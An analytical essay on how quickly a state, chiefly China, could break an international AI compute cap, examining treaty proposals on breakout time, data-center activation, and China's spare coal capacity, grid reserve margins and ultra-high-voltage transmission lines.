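# China's Spare Electricity and Its AI Breakout Time

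## Breakout, activation time and the claim about China's electricity

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that developers may use to train AI models. A complete halt to training also counts. Training is the stage in which a developer makes a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips for weeks or months. Inference is the later stage, in which the finished model answers its users. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that a limit can apply to that total or to the speed of the hardware, in FLOP per second. They compare eight proposals for international AI agreements that depend on controlling the hardware.

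No such agreement exists yet. Talks on AI safety came out of the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome while Washington issued no matching statement. An effective compute cap would need both countries, since most leading AI developers work in one or the other. China adds power plants and transmission lines faster than any other country but holds far fewer AI chips than the United States. A state that broke a compute cap would need chips, buildings and electricity before it could train anything, which raises the question of whether China's lead in electricity would let it finish first.

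Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to break a compute cap and its completion of a forbidden training run. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more, so that other governments could detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond before it succeeded.

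### What the proposals say about breakout

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. The most detailed text since then is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10^22. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft, used about three times that much compute in training.

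Several articles of the MIRI draft deal with breakout. Parties must move every cluster larger than 16 top-end chips into declared facilities, where other states can monitor it and, if necessary, disable it. If inspectors cannot determine what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. The governing council may limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, because a large stockpile would shorten a state's breakout time after it leaves. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large clusters or permanently disable them.

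Scher and colleagues measure breakout time up to the creation of a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much computing that takes, so the date can't be calculated. The completion of a training run of a stated size is a more useful endpoint, because the number and speed of the chips determine how long the run takes.

The drafters face a hard choice about whether to keep the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a stock of working chips might make breakout too quick to stop, and that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could stretch it to a decade or more. They would still keep the chips, partly for the value of permitted AI services and partly because they trust inspectors to track them. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes choosing a breakout time of two to three years first, then setting the permitted chips and models to fit it, and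 destroying the strongest existing models if necessary. The wide margin allows for error, because AI models help to build their successors and a supposed three years could turn out to be one. That is a sensible reason for caution, but the essay contains no calculation linking the number of chips to the number of months, and the author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, ties a treaty deadline to physical construction. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest completed build of a frontier data center took around four months, and the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt site was 12 months, so Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. That is a third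 of the notice period in the MIRI draft, and it covers only construction, not the training that would follow.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, tries to make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous by reversing the growth in computing power that took place under it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China would trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centers that the other side could inspect. If the deal broke down, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could destroy the other's newer chips with remote kill switches or by striking data centers deliberately built in third countries. A state that broke out would then have roughly the computing power it had before the deal.

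Growth during a pause shortens the time available for a response. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader that has stopped and a follower six months behind that secretly continues. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years if computing power doubles every six months during the pause. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. These figures are not a forecast, because the inputs are assumptions, several of them from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also counts chips, data centers and electricity together as "compute" and assumes that every chip is always running. A real state might have chips in a warehouse, or in a data center without power, and would need time to bring them into use.

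### Activation time and training time

That extra time is activation time, the part of breakout time spent powering, cooling and connecting the chips and getting them to work before training starts. The rest is training time.

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a data-center chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. The MIRI draft puts it at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. The unit does not account for electricity use or for memory, which also affects how well a chip trains AI models.

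Training time depends heavily on the size of the run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a faster 8-bit format, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours, so a state with a large cluster could technically violate the MIRI draft in that time. A run that gave its rivals real cause for fear would be far larger. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the same 100,000 chips almost four months.

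Before any of that, the state has to assemble several things.

- It needs the chips themselves, in servers. It may own them already, take them from other work, or have to make, buy or smuggle them.
- The building must have room for the racks and floors that can bear their weight.
- Power means a connection to the grid or a plant on the site, together with the transformers and switchgear that bring the voltage down to what servers can use.
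- Cooling has to match the power supply, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat.
- The network must join the chips closely enough for them to work on one model. In a design for 8,192 chips that Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite, 256 switches next to the servers connect to 36 central ones. Copper cable works over about 3 meters and the cheaper kinds of optical cable over about 50, so the layout has to be dense and exact.
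- Fault-finding comes last. Technicians have to find dead chips, loose connectors and dirty optical fibers before the cluster can run as a whole.

Faults continue after training begins. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta had a working cluster and experienced staff. A hastily built cluster with unfamiliar chips could well do worse in its first weeks.

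Most of these jobs can go on side by side, and then the slowest one sets the date. Suppose that a state has its chips in hand, that the building takes nine months, cooling ten and power fourteen, and that a month of fault-finding follows. Activation takes 15 months. If the power arrived after six months instead, the state would still be waiting for the cooling, and activation would take 11. It would have gained four months from an eight-month improvement. Any further improvement in the power supply would gain it nothing at all. (These durations are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

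The time needed to complete the list also depends on where the chips are when the state decides to break out. Chips that already serve users in a working data center have power and cooling, so the main delay may be rewiring them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, for example, 128 chips while keeping the links between groups too slow for training. A state that broke out would have to replace those slow links. Chips switched off under the agreement might still be in a finished data hall, but the utility could have promised their electricity to another customer. New chips with no data hall ready for them would need every item on the list.

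A large breakout would also be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above roughly 10 megawatts, and 100,000 H100s draw many times that. A state could spread its chips over smaller sites and train across them, and Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring fairly small data centers for this reason. Even so, a government planning a very large run should expect its rivals to see the work in progress, and if they do, the speed of activation matters more than its secrecy.

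### Power, energy and capacity

Claims about national electricity supplies often confuse several quantities. Power is the rate at which a machine produces or uses electricity, and energy is the total it produces or uses over time. A data center that draws 1 megawatt (MW) for an hour uses 1 megawatt-hour of energy. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW.

The headline figure for a power plant is its nameplate capacity, the most power it can produce under ideal conditions. Few plants run at that level all year. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a period divided by what it would have produced at full power throughout. Firm capacity is the power the grid can rely on at the hour of greatest need. Where demand peaks after dark, a solar farm's firm capacity is close to zero, even if its capacity factor is high.

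A data center's IT power is what its servers and network equipment draw. The whole building draws more because of cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total power divided by its IT power.

For example, Teague and colleagues put the draw of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone, and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. If the IT power is 150 MW and the PUE is 1.2, the site needs 180 MW, or about 1.6 million megawatt-hours over a year of constant running. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 15 percent would need a nameplate capacity of 1,200 MW to produce that much energy in a year. It would produce nothing at night, so it could not run the cluster without batteries, other plants or a transmission line from elsewhere. A coal unit with one-sixth the nameplate capacity, 200 MW, would supply the 180 MW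 day and night if the grid could count on 90 percent of its capacity.

The conversion from chips to megawatts is rough. The same example works out at 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per H100, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e, or 1 kilowatt each. The figure also varies between makes of chip, and less efficient chips need more electricity per H100e, which matters for a country that has to rely on its own designs.

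### The "electron gap"

OpenAI has done much to spread the argument that electricity gives China an advantage in AI. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) describes an "electron gap", reporting that China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total installed US capacity. The United States added 51 GW that year, according to OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity*, which calls electrons "the new oil". In an October letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI (2025) asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year.

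Others in the industry have said much the same. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds very large clusters, has called electricity the key constraint on the growth of AI. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) quotes his prediction that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Congress in 2025 that the United States needed energy "in all forms". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, citing cheaper energy and lighter regulation.

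China does generate much more electricity than the United States. By Yew and Wen's figures, it produced 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much. The 429 GW is weaker evidence because it measures nameplate capacity, which counts a gigawatt of solar panels the same as a gigawatt of coal. OpenAI blurs the difference between capacity and output by calling this figure "electricity growth". The company is also arguing for its own interests. In the document that introduced the gap, it asks for faster permits, federal loan guarantees for chip purchases and priority access to scarce electrical equipment, all of which would help it build.

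The argument is well supported for the commercial and national competition that all of these people are talking about, in which companies buy more chips every quarter and need new power for each batch. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) models the returns on data centers in different countries and finds that "time to power", meaning how soon a project can get electricity, matters most, well ahead of energy prices and tax incentives. A country where projects wait years for a grid connection will fall behind one without that delay.

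None of the argument's proponents applies it to breakout. A state that breaks a compute cap is working towards a single date, mostly with chips it already has. Some of those chips will have power from the start, and the government could power the others by cutting off less urgent users, which a company waiting for a grid connection cannot do. The amount of power needed is also smaller than the talk of hundreds of gigawatts suggests. At 180 MW for every 100,000 H100s, a million of them need 1.8 GW. That is a small fraction of the capacity either country added in 2024, even after a steep discount for the hours when solar panels and wind turbines stand idle. Neither country would be short of electricity in total for a run of that size. The difference would depend on how soon each could deliver it to the chips, and on whether anything else on the list took longer.

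## How much spare generating capacity China has

China added 543 GW of nameplate capacity in 2025, including 311 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* (2026). That was about a quarter more than the 429 GW that OpenAI cites for 2024, though some articles misdate the 543 GW to that year. Total capacity was 3,950 GW in February 2026 and passed 4,000 GW in May, which is more than the power sectors of the United States, the European Union, India, Russia and Japan combined, according to Logan in *China Energy Brief*. It was 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026).

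China added 113 GW of generating capacity other than wind and solar in 2025. *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), by the rating agency Lianhe (联合资信), gives the non-fossil share of capacity and its change over the year, which together imply about 90 GW of new coal and gas plants. Nuclear reactors added 1.1 GW, and most of the rest was hydropower.

| Source | Added in 2025 (GW) | Total at end of 2025 (GW) | Latest total in 2026 (GW) |
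|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 311 | 1,200 | 1,330 (October) |
| Wind | 119 | 640 | 710 (October) |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | about 90 | 1,539 | about 1,600 (October) |
| Hydro | about 22 | 448 | 454 (June) |
| Nuclear | 1 | 63 | about 65 (May) |
| All sources | 543 | 3,890 | 4,160 (October) |

The October figure for thermal plants is the total minus the other rows. Coal plants account for about 1,300 GW of it, and gas and biomass plants for most of the rest. The nuclear row uses Chinese statistics. The US Energy Information Administration counts 58.7 GW at 60 reactors in *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026), because it uses a lower capacity rating for each reactor.

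Construction has slowed in 2026. Solar capacity grew by about 130 GW in the first ten months, well under half of the previous year's increase. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, began the year expecting more than 400 GW of new plants of all kinds. By late October it had lowered its forecast to just over 350 GW, according to 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). That is still a very large number, but a straight-line projection of the 2025 record to 2030 will be too high.

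### The plan to 2030 and the time it takes to build

The government's targets for 2030 imply slower growth in renewable capacity than in 2025. *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?* (Patel and Liu, 2026) reports a goal of 3,500 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, up from 2,340 GW at the end of 2025. Wind and solar should reach at least 2,800 GW, which requires adding about 160 GW a year from mid-2026. Developers built 430 GW in 2025. China met its previous wind and solar target six years early, so the new target may also be low.

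Hydropower should grow from 450 GW to 570 GW, but 94 GW of that increase is pumped storage. A pumped-storage plant uses electricity to lift water into a reservoir and recovers most of that electricity when the water flows back down, so it can move energy from midday to the evening but does not add any.

Meeting the renewables target would add 1,160 GW, and the 36 reactors now under construction will eventually add 38.9 GW. Reaching the round figure of 1,500 GW from all sources over the five years would therefore require about 300 GW more, mainly from coal and gas.

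Construction times determine how much of this could help a state that had already decided to break a compute cap. According to the EIA, Chinese reactors completed between 2012 and 2021 took an average of six years to build, compared with about nine worldwide. Its more recent range for China is five to seven years. Large dams and pumped-storage plants typically take at least as long as reactors. A coal plant usually takes two to three years and a gas plant about two. Wind farms take one to two years, and a large solar farm can be finished in under a year. These times exclude planning and approval.

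A breakout lasting about a year could therefore use new solar farms, some new wind farms, and any other power plants that were nearly complete when it began.

### From nameplate to firm capacity

Two conversions show how much of the 543 GW a data center could use. The first turns nameplate capacity into average output. Chinese statistics record operating hours, the number of hours at full power that would have produced a plant's actual output for the year. Solar farms averaged 1,088 hours in 2025. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a capacity factor of 12.4 percent, so 311 GW of new panels produce about 39 GW on average.

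The second conversion counts only firm capacity. Patel and Liu report official targets for wind farms to provide at least 11 percent of their installed capacity in critical supply periods by 2030, and solar farms 6 percent. Both figures include the contribution of on-site batteries, and today's values may be lower. The table applies these targets to the wind and solar farms built in 2025, and uses assumed values of 90 percent for thermal and nuclear plants and 50 percent for hydro.

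| Source | Added in 2025 (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) | Firm share | Firm capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 311 | 12.4% | 39 | 6% | 19 |
| Wind | 119 | 22.6% | 27 | 11% | 13 |
| Coal and gas | 90 | 47.3% | 43 | 90% | 81 |
| Hydro | 22 | 38.4% | 8 | 50% | 11 |
| Nuclear | 1 | 89.1% | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| Total | 543 | | 118 | | 125 |

The 543 GW that China built provides about 118 GW of average output and 125 GW of firm capacity. The two totals are close by coincidence, since they come from different plants. Wind and solar supply more than half of the average output but only a quarter of the firm capacity. Coal and gas plants supply about two-thirds of the firm capacity, although they make up only a sixth of the 543 GW.

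An official forecast gives a similar ratio. *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (廖, 2026) reports that the Electricity Council at the time expected 400 GW of new plants in 2026, which would add only about 100 GW of effective generating capacity, a quarter of their nameplate capacity. The same ratio would put the effective capacity added in 2025 at about 136 GW.

The Council also expected peak load on the grid to rise by about 100 GW in 2026, so a year of record construction would leave China with roughly the same margin at the peak as before. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars take up new firm capacity almost as fast as developers build it. The construction rate, which most talk of an "electron gap" relies on, is therefore a poor guide to how much power is spare. The spare power comes mainly from plants that China already has.

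### Idle coal plants

Thermal plants ran for the equivalent of 4,147 hours at full power in 2025, or 47 percent of the year, which was 232 hours fewer than in 2024. That average includes gas plants, but more recent data allow an estimate for coal alone. China's National Energy Administration (国家能源局, 2026) put coal's share of generation at 49.1 percent by the end of September 2026. At that share, coal plants produced between 3.7 and 4 trillion kilowatt-hours in nine months, depending on whether the percentage refers to generation or to consumption, which is somewhat larger. That is an average output of 560 to 600 GW from about 1,300 GW of coal plants, or 43 to 47 percent of their capacity.

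The gap has widened because China keeps building coal plants while their output falls. *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026) reports that new wind, solar and biomass generation covered 97.1 percent of the growth in electricity use in 2025. Thermal generation fell by 1 percent that year, its first annual drop in a decade, according to The Standard's *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years* (2026). Coal generation fell again in each month from July to September 2026, by 1.9 to 4.6 percent from a year earlier.

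Companies keep half-used plants open partly because they are paid to. A policy that began in 2026 pays generators to be available at peak demand, as well as for the electricity they sell, according to *China*, a case study by the renewable energy network REN21. Patel and Liu quote Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia, who points out that coal projects have won approval on the grounds that the country needs them at the peak. Much of the idleness is therefore deliberate, because operators run a plant hard on the few hundred evenings a year when supply is tight and lightly the rest of the time.

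Unused capacity at existing coal plants is the most useful kind of spare capacity for a state that needs power quickly, because the boiler, turbine, transformer and grid connection are already in place. Operators can usually bring a coal unit from half load to full load within an hour or so, while a cold unit takes up to a day. Running either at higher output uses more coal and requires more maintenance later.

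A single training run would need little coal compared with what China has in stock. State-dispatched power plants held about 210 million tonnes in the autumn of 2026, enough for 35 days, according to 凤凰网财经's *国家能源局：三季度煤电发电量同比连降，今冬能源电力供应有保障* (2026). They were therefore burning about 6 million tonnes a day, or roughly 0.43 kilograms for each kilowatt-hour. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about 210,000 tonnes, a thousandth of the stock.

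To supply the 1.8 GW that a million H100s need, China would have to raise the average output of its coal plants by 0.14 percentage points of capacity. Even if less efficient Chinese chips needed several times as much power, the increase would be small. Generating 1.8 GW for a year would burn about 7 million tonnes of coal, and Chinese mines produced 4.83 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production in December 2025* (2026).

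The government has also been preparing mines that can raise their output on demand. According to the National Energy Administration's October briefing, 12 large new mines approved in 2026 have a combined reserve capacity of 22.6 million tonnes a year. At the rate above, that could fuel about 6 GW of generation all year. New mines take years to open, though, so most of this reserve is not yet available.

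### When the spare capacity disappears

Electricity use in 2026 should reach about 10.8 trillion kilowatt-hours, an average load of about 1,230 GW. In July the Council forecast a peak of 1,570 to 1,630 GW for the year, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). The load on the grid then set four records in the third quarter. The grid has nearly 400 GW more to spare in an average hour than at the peak, but a data center that runs day and night needs power at both times.

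Grid planners measure spare capacity by the reserve margin, the percentage by which firm capacity exceeds peak demand. This margin depends heavily on how much each kind of plant can supply at the peak. The table compares a favorable evening with a bad one, using the plants that existed in October 2026 and a peak demand of 1,600 GW. The shares of capacity available at the peak are assumptions, except those for wind and solar on the favorable evening, which are official figures.

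| | Installed (GW) | Favorable evening | Bad evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 1,600 | 90%: 1,440 GW | 85%: 1,360 GW |
| Hydro | 454 | 60%: 272 GW | 40%: 182 GW |
| Nuclear | 65 | 90%: 59 GW | 90%: 59 GW |
| Wind | 710 | 11%: 78 GW | 5%: 36 GW |
| Solar | 1,330 | 6%: 80 GW | 0%: 0 GW |
| Firm capacity | | 1,929 GW | 1,637 GW |
| Spare at a peak of 1,600 GW | | 329 GW | 37 GW |
| Reserve margin | | 21% | 2% |

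Batteries would help for a few hours, but they cannot do much about a shortage that lasts for days. By the end of September, China had 167 GW of batteries and similar new storage, which could run at full power for an average of 2.6 hours. Operators can charge them at night from coal plants that would otherwise be idle and discharge them after sunset, which could turn a 2 percent margin into a comfortable one for the worst part of an evening.

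Heat is the most common cause of tight power supply in the evening, because air conditioners are still running when the sun goes down. In February, the Council forecast that some provinces in the southwest, center and east would be short of power in the summer, and that supplies from other provinces would close most of the gap.

Some of the surplus in this year's statistics is due to mild summer weather. Eastern and central China were cooler in the summer of 2026 than in 2025, and several typhoons came ashore. *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (林, 2026) reports that electricity use grew by only 1.6 percent in the third quarter, after 5.5 percent in the second. Household use fell by more than 10 percent in seven provinces. If demand had kept growing at the second quarter's rate, the average load that summer would have been about 50 GW higher.

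Drought reduces hydropower, often in the same hot weeks. Hydro plants are concentrated in the southwest, and Yunnan, Sichuan and Tibet have about 60 percent of the country's hydropower resources, according to Lianhe's analysis. The fall from 60 to 40 percent in the table removes about 90 GW, more than the combined output of all the reactors in China. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in August 2022, when a drought during a heatwave cut Sichuan's hydropower by about half and the province ordered factories to close. Coal plants elsewhere had spare capacity, but not enough of their power could reach Sichuan.

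A fuel shortage is worse for a breakout plan that depends on coal, because it affects the idle plants themselves. From the second half of 2020, growth in Chinese coal production slowed, imports fell and prices rose sharply, while regulations limited what plants could charge for electricity. By the autumn of 2021 many plants lost money on each unit they sold, and provinces across the country rationed power even though China had enough power plants. The government has since pushed mines to produce more and required long-term contracts between mines and power companies, and a 35-day stock of coal gives it some time to respond.

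Fuel supply is still a risk. In October 2026 energy officials described coal production in the main mining provinces as gradually recovering, which implies that it had fallen earlier. The Council expects electricity supply and demand to balance over the winter, but warns that widespread cold or a fuel shortage could leave some places short of power at peak hours.

None of these conditions would necessarily stop a forbidden training run. Even on the bad evening, the margin of 37 GW is 20 times what a million H100s would draw. But a region can be short of power even when the country as a whole has spare capacity. *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026), a report by the city's economic commission (上海市经济信息化委), puts Shanghai's summer peak in 2025 at 42.2 GW. The city's own power plants never produced more than 23.7 GW that year, so a large new data center there would depend on other provinces to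 supply power when it was needed.

### Two estimates of the surplus

Commentators most often quote an estimate from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which in 2025 expected China to have roughly 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030. That is about three times the power the bank expected all the world's data centers to need by then. The bank's analysts calculated the figure for the country as a whole by subtracting expected demand from expected supply.

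Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimate in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that by 2030 China will be able to power 280 GW of data centers equipped with American hardware, more than twice the US figure. They start from existing plants and recent rates of construction, and count the supply that could reliably serve data centers after each country has met normal growth in its other demand. They include power plants built at the data centers, allow for current waiting times for transformers and gas turbines, and exclude electricity that would cost more than $80 per megawatt-hour.

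Goujon and colleagues then correct for the chips that China can get. They calculate that a Huawei system built from Ascend 910C chips needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system to provide the same computing power. With Huawei's system, 280 GW of electricity in China would therefore provide as much computing power as about 110 GW in data centers with Nvidia equipment. The power plants would still have to produce the full 280 GW and burn the fuel for it.

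"Surplus" means something different in each estimate. Goldman Sachs counts capacity that would be left over, whether or not anyone could build data centers to use it, while Rhodium counts supply that data centers could buy at a certain price. Not all of the 400 GW is free to use, because every grid must hold some plants in reserve for breakdowns and unusual weather. If China's peak grew by 100 GW a year, it would reach about 2,000 GW in 2030, and a 15 percent reserve would take up 300 GW.

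The two surpluses also consist largely of the same power plants. Goujon and colleagues expect underused coal plants to provide the electricity in the near term. Their figure for coal additions, about 100 GW a year, is a little high, since coal and gas together grew by about 90 GW in 2025. But coal plants could still produce 280 GW more on average if they ran at about two-thirds of capacity instead of just under half.

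The difficulty would be meeting peak demand. On the favorable evening in the table above, 280 GW of data centers would reduce spare capacity from 329 GW to about 50 GW, a reserve margin of about 3 percent. On a bad evening, the grid would be more than 240 GW short. Fuel would also be a serious concern. If coal supplied all 280 GW, the plants would burn another billion tonnes a year, more than a fifth of what Chinese mines produced in 2025. A coal stock that now lasts 35 days would last about 24. China could supply data centers on this scale by 2030 only if it also built more firm capacity or storage, or if the data centers reduced their load on the worst evenings.

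Demand will determine whether the surplus grows or shrinks before then. Electricity use reached 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, up 5 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). Another five years at that rate would bring it to about 13.3 trillion, an increase of 2.9 trillion. The renewables plan aims to add 2 trillion kilowatt-hours of annual generation by 2030, and the reactors under construction could add 0.3 trillion if all were finished. Coal and gas plants would have to produce most of the remaining 0.6 trillion, which would use up about 70 GW of their idle output. If demand grew by 4 percent a year instead, renewables and nuclear would cover the whole increase. The Council forecasts growth of 4 to 4.5 percent for 2026.

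China's own plans for computing are well below either estimate. *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (王, 2026) reports that the National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, about 6 percent of the country's electricity. That averages about 91 GW, a third of the supply that Rhodium thinks possible.

A state breaking a compute cap would ignore the $80 limit, and it could act before 2030, using the power plants that exist at the time. The idle part of today's coal fleet could power a run on a million H100s, or on Chinese chips that draw two or three times as much power, in almost any week of the year. However, the coal plant and the data center may be in different provinces, a problem illustrated by Shanghai's summer peak.

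## How ultra-high-voltage lines move the power, and where they fall short

Most of China's coal, wind, sunshine and large rivers are in the north and west, while most of its factories and big cities are in the east and south. For decades, trains carried coal to power plants near the cities. By the early 2000s the coal railways were almost full, according to 中国网's *从山西出发，我国特高压20年了，发生了哪些故事？* (2026). State Grid, the state company that runs the grid in most of the country, decided to move more of the energy as electricity. In August 2006 it began building China's first ultra-high-voltage (UHV) line, in the coal province of Shanxi. UHV lines carry alternating current at 1,000 kV or more, or direct current at 800 kV or more.

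### Why high voltage reduces losses

Electric current heats the wire it flows through, and the customer never receives the energy that escapes as heat. For a line with current I and resistance R, the power lost is:

loss = I² × R

The power a line carries equals its voltage times its current, so doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power. The power lost as heat in the line is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to a quarter.

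The Jinping–Sunan line has carried hydropower from the southwest to the east coast since 2012. It is 2,093 kilometers long and carries 7,200 MW at 4,500 amperes, according to a 2013 presentation by C-EPRI, a Chinese supplier of converter equipment. One conductor is at +800 kV and the other at −800 kV, so the voltage between them is 1,600 kV. If their combined resistance is 20 ohms (an assumed but realistic value), the line loses 4,500² × 20, or 405 MW, which is 5.6 percent of the power sent. At half the voltage, it would need 9,000 amperes to carry the same power and would lose 1,620 MW, or 22.5 percent. Reducing the loss to 405 MW would then take conductors with four times as much metal.

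Ordinary grids use alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, because transformers can easily change its voltage. On a very long line, some of the current only charges and discharges the line, which leaves less capacity for useful power. The grids at both ends must also stay synchronized. Direct current avoids both problems but needs expensive equipment at each end. Engineers generally choose direct current for point-to-point overhead lines longer than about 600 to 800 kilometers, and alternating current to connect neighboring networks.

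The expensive equipment is in the converter stations. At the sending end, transformers adjust the voltage of the alternating current, and stacks of electronic switches turn it into direct current. The receiving station reverses the process and feeds the local grid. Operators can set the flow on the line directly and change it within minutes. Most existing stations need a strong alternating-current grid around them to work reliably. Stations that use a newer technology, the voltage-source converter, don't need one, according to *Done right, China’s UHV grid can help phase out coal*, a Dialogue Earth article by researchers at the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor.

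A direct-current line cannot supply a data center, or any other customer, between its two ends without another converter station. A data center near the receiving end still depends on the local grid. The newest line, for example, ends at Hefei in Anhui province, where eight ordinary lines carry its power to other cities.

### The network and its planned growth

China had 46 UHV lines at the end of 2025, 22 alternating-current and 24 direct-current, according to Global Transmission's *China completes 46 UHV projects with 62,000 plus km lines by 2025*. State Grid opened a direct-current line from northern Shaanxi to Anhui in June 2026 and an alternating-current line in Shandong in October, bringing the total to 48. State Grid runs 44 of them, according to Xinhua's *我国特高压外送迎来首个“万亿级”省区* (2026).

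Dialogue Earth puts the combined capacity of the UHV lines at about 300 GW at the end of 2025, more than 70 percent of all transmission capacity between regions and provinces. State Grid gives a figure of 380 GW, which includes its lower-voltage lines. The largest line, Changji–Guquan, can carry 12 GW about 3,300 kilometers from Xinjiang to Anhui at 1,100 kV. Most newer direct-current lines carry 8 GW each, which could supply data centers with more than four million H100s.

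Construction usually takes two to three years. The first UHV line took almost two and a half years. State Grid began the line from Qinghai to Henan in November 2018 (Enerdata, *State Grid commissions new 800 kV UHVDC power line in China*), and it opened in 2020. The new line in Shandong took only 16 months (贾, 2026, *烟威1000千伏特高压交流输变电工程竣工投产*), but it lies within one province. Changji–Guquan took three years and nine months from approval in December 2015 to operation. Long American lines often take a decade or more.

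If China broke a compute cap, foreign sanctions would do little to delay its ultra-high-voltage lines. Even the first one had no imported main equipment in its substations. The control system of the Shaanxi–Anhui line is Chinese from the chips to the software, according to Xinhua's *延安送电大别山 西电东送再添战略大动脉* (2026). Zheng (2026) reports in *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* that China also has about 60 percent of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity.

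China plans to invest about 5 trillion yuan (more than $700 billion) in its grid from 2026 to 2030. Most of that will pay for ordinary lines, substations and local networks. State Grid aims to open 15 more direct-current UHV lines by 2030. The Shaanxi–Anhui line cost about 20.5 billion yuan for 1,055 kilometers, according to 第一财经's *特高压直流输电通道陕北至安徽±800千伏直流输电工程投运送电* (2026). Fifteen lines at that price would use about 6 percent of the budget.

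The government's target is lower than State Grid's. Its plan for the power system, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划* (2026), would raise west-to-east transmission capacity from 340 GW to more than 420 GW by 2030. The increase equals about ten lines, according to Yu, Norman and Huang (2026) of Global Energy Monitor. They calculate that the large wind and solar bases in the north and west would need about 27 dedicated lines to export the output of the 315 GW meant for other provinces. Even State Grid's 15 lines would leave much of that output without a route east.

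### Lines that run below capacity

An 8 GW line running at full power all year would carry 70 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours). Planners usually design such a line to carry about 36 TWh a year, or 51 percent of that maximum. The table compares this design figure with what several lines have carried.

| Line | Capacity (GW) | Period | Electricity sent (TWh) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
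| Typical design | 8 | One year | 36 | 51% |
| Eight lines from Inner Mongolia | 48.7 | 2025 | 188.6 | 44% |
| Gansu–Hunan | 8 | January 1 to August 27, 2026 | 21.8 | 48% |
| Gansu–Shandong | 8 | January 1 to November 15, 2026 | 40.2 | 66% |
| Qinghai–Henan | 8 | Any year so far | Under 20.6 | Under 30% |

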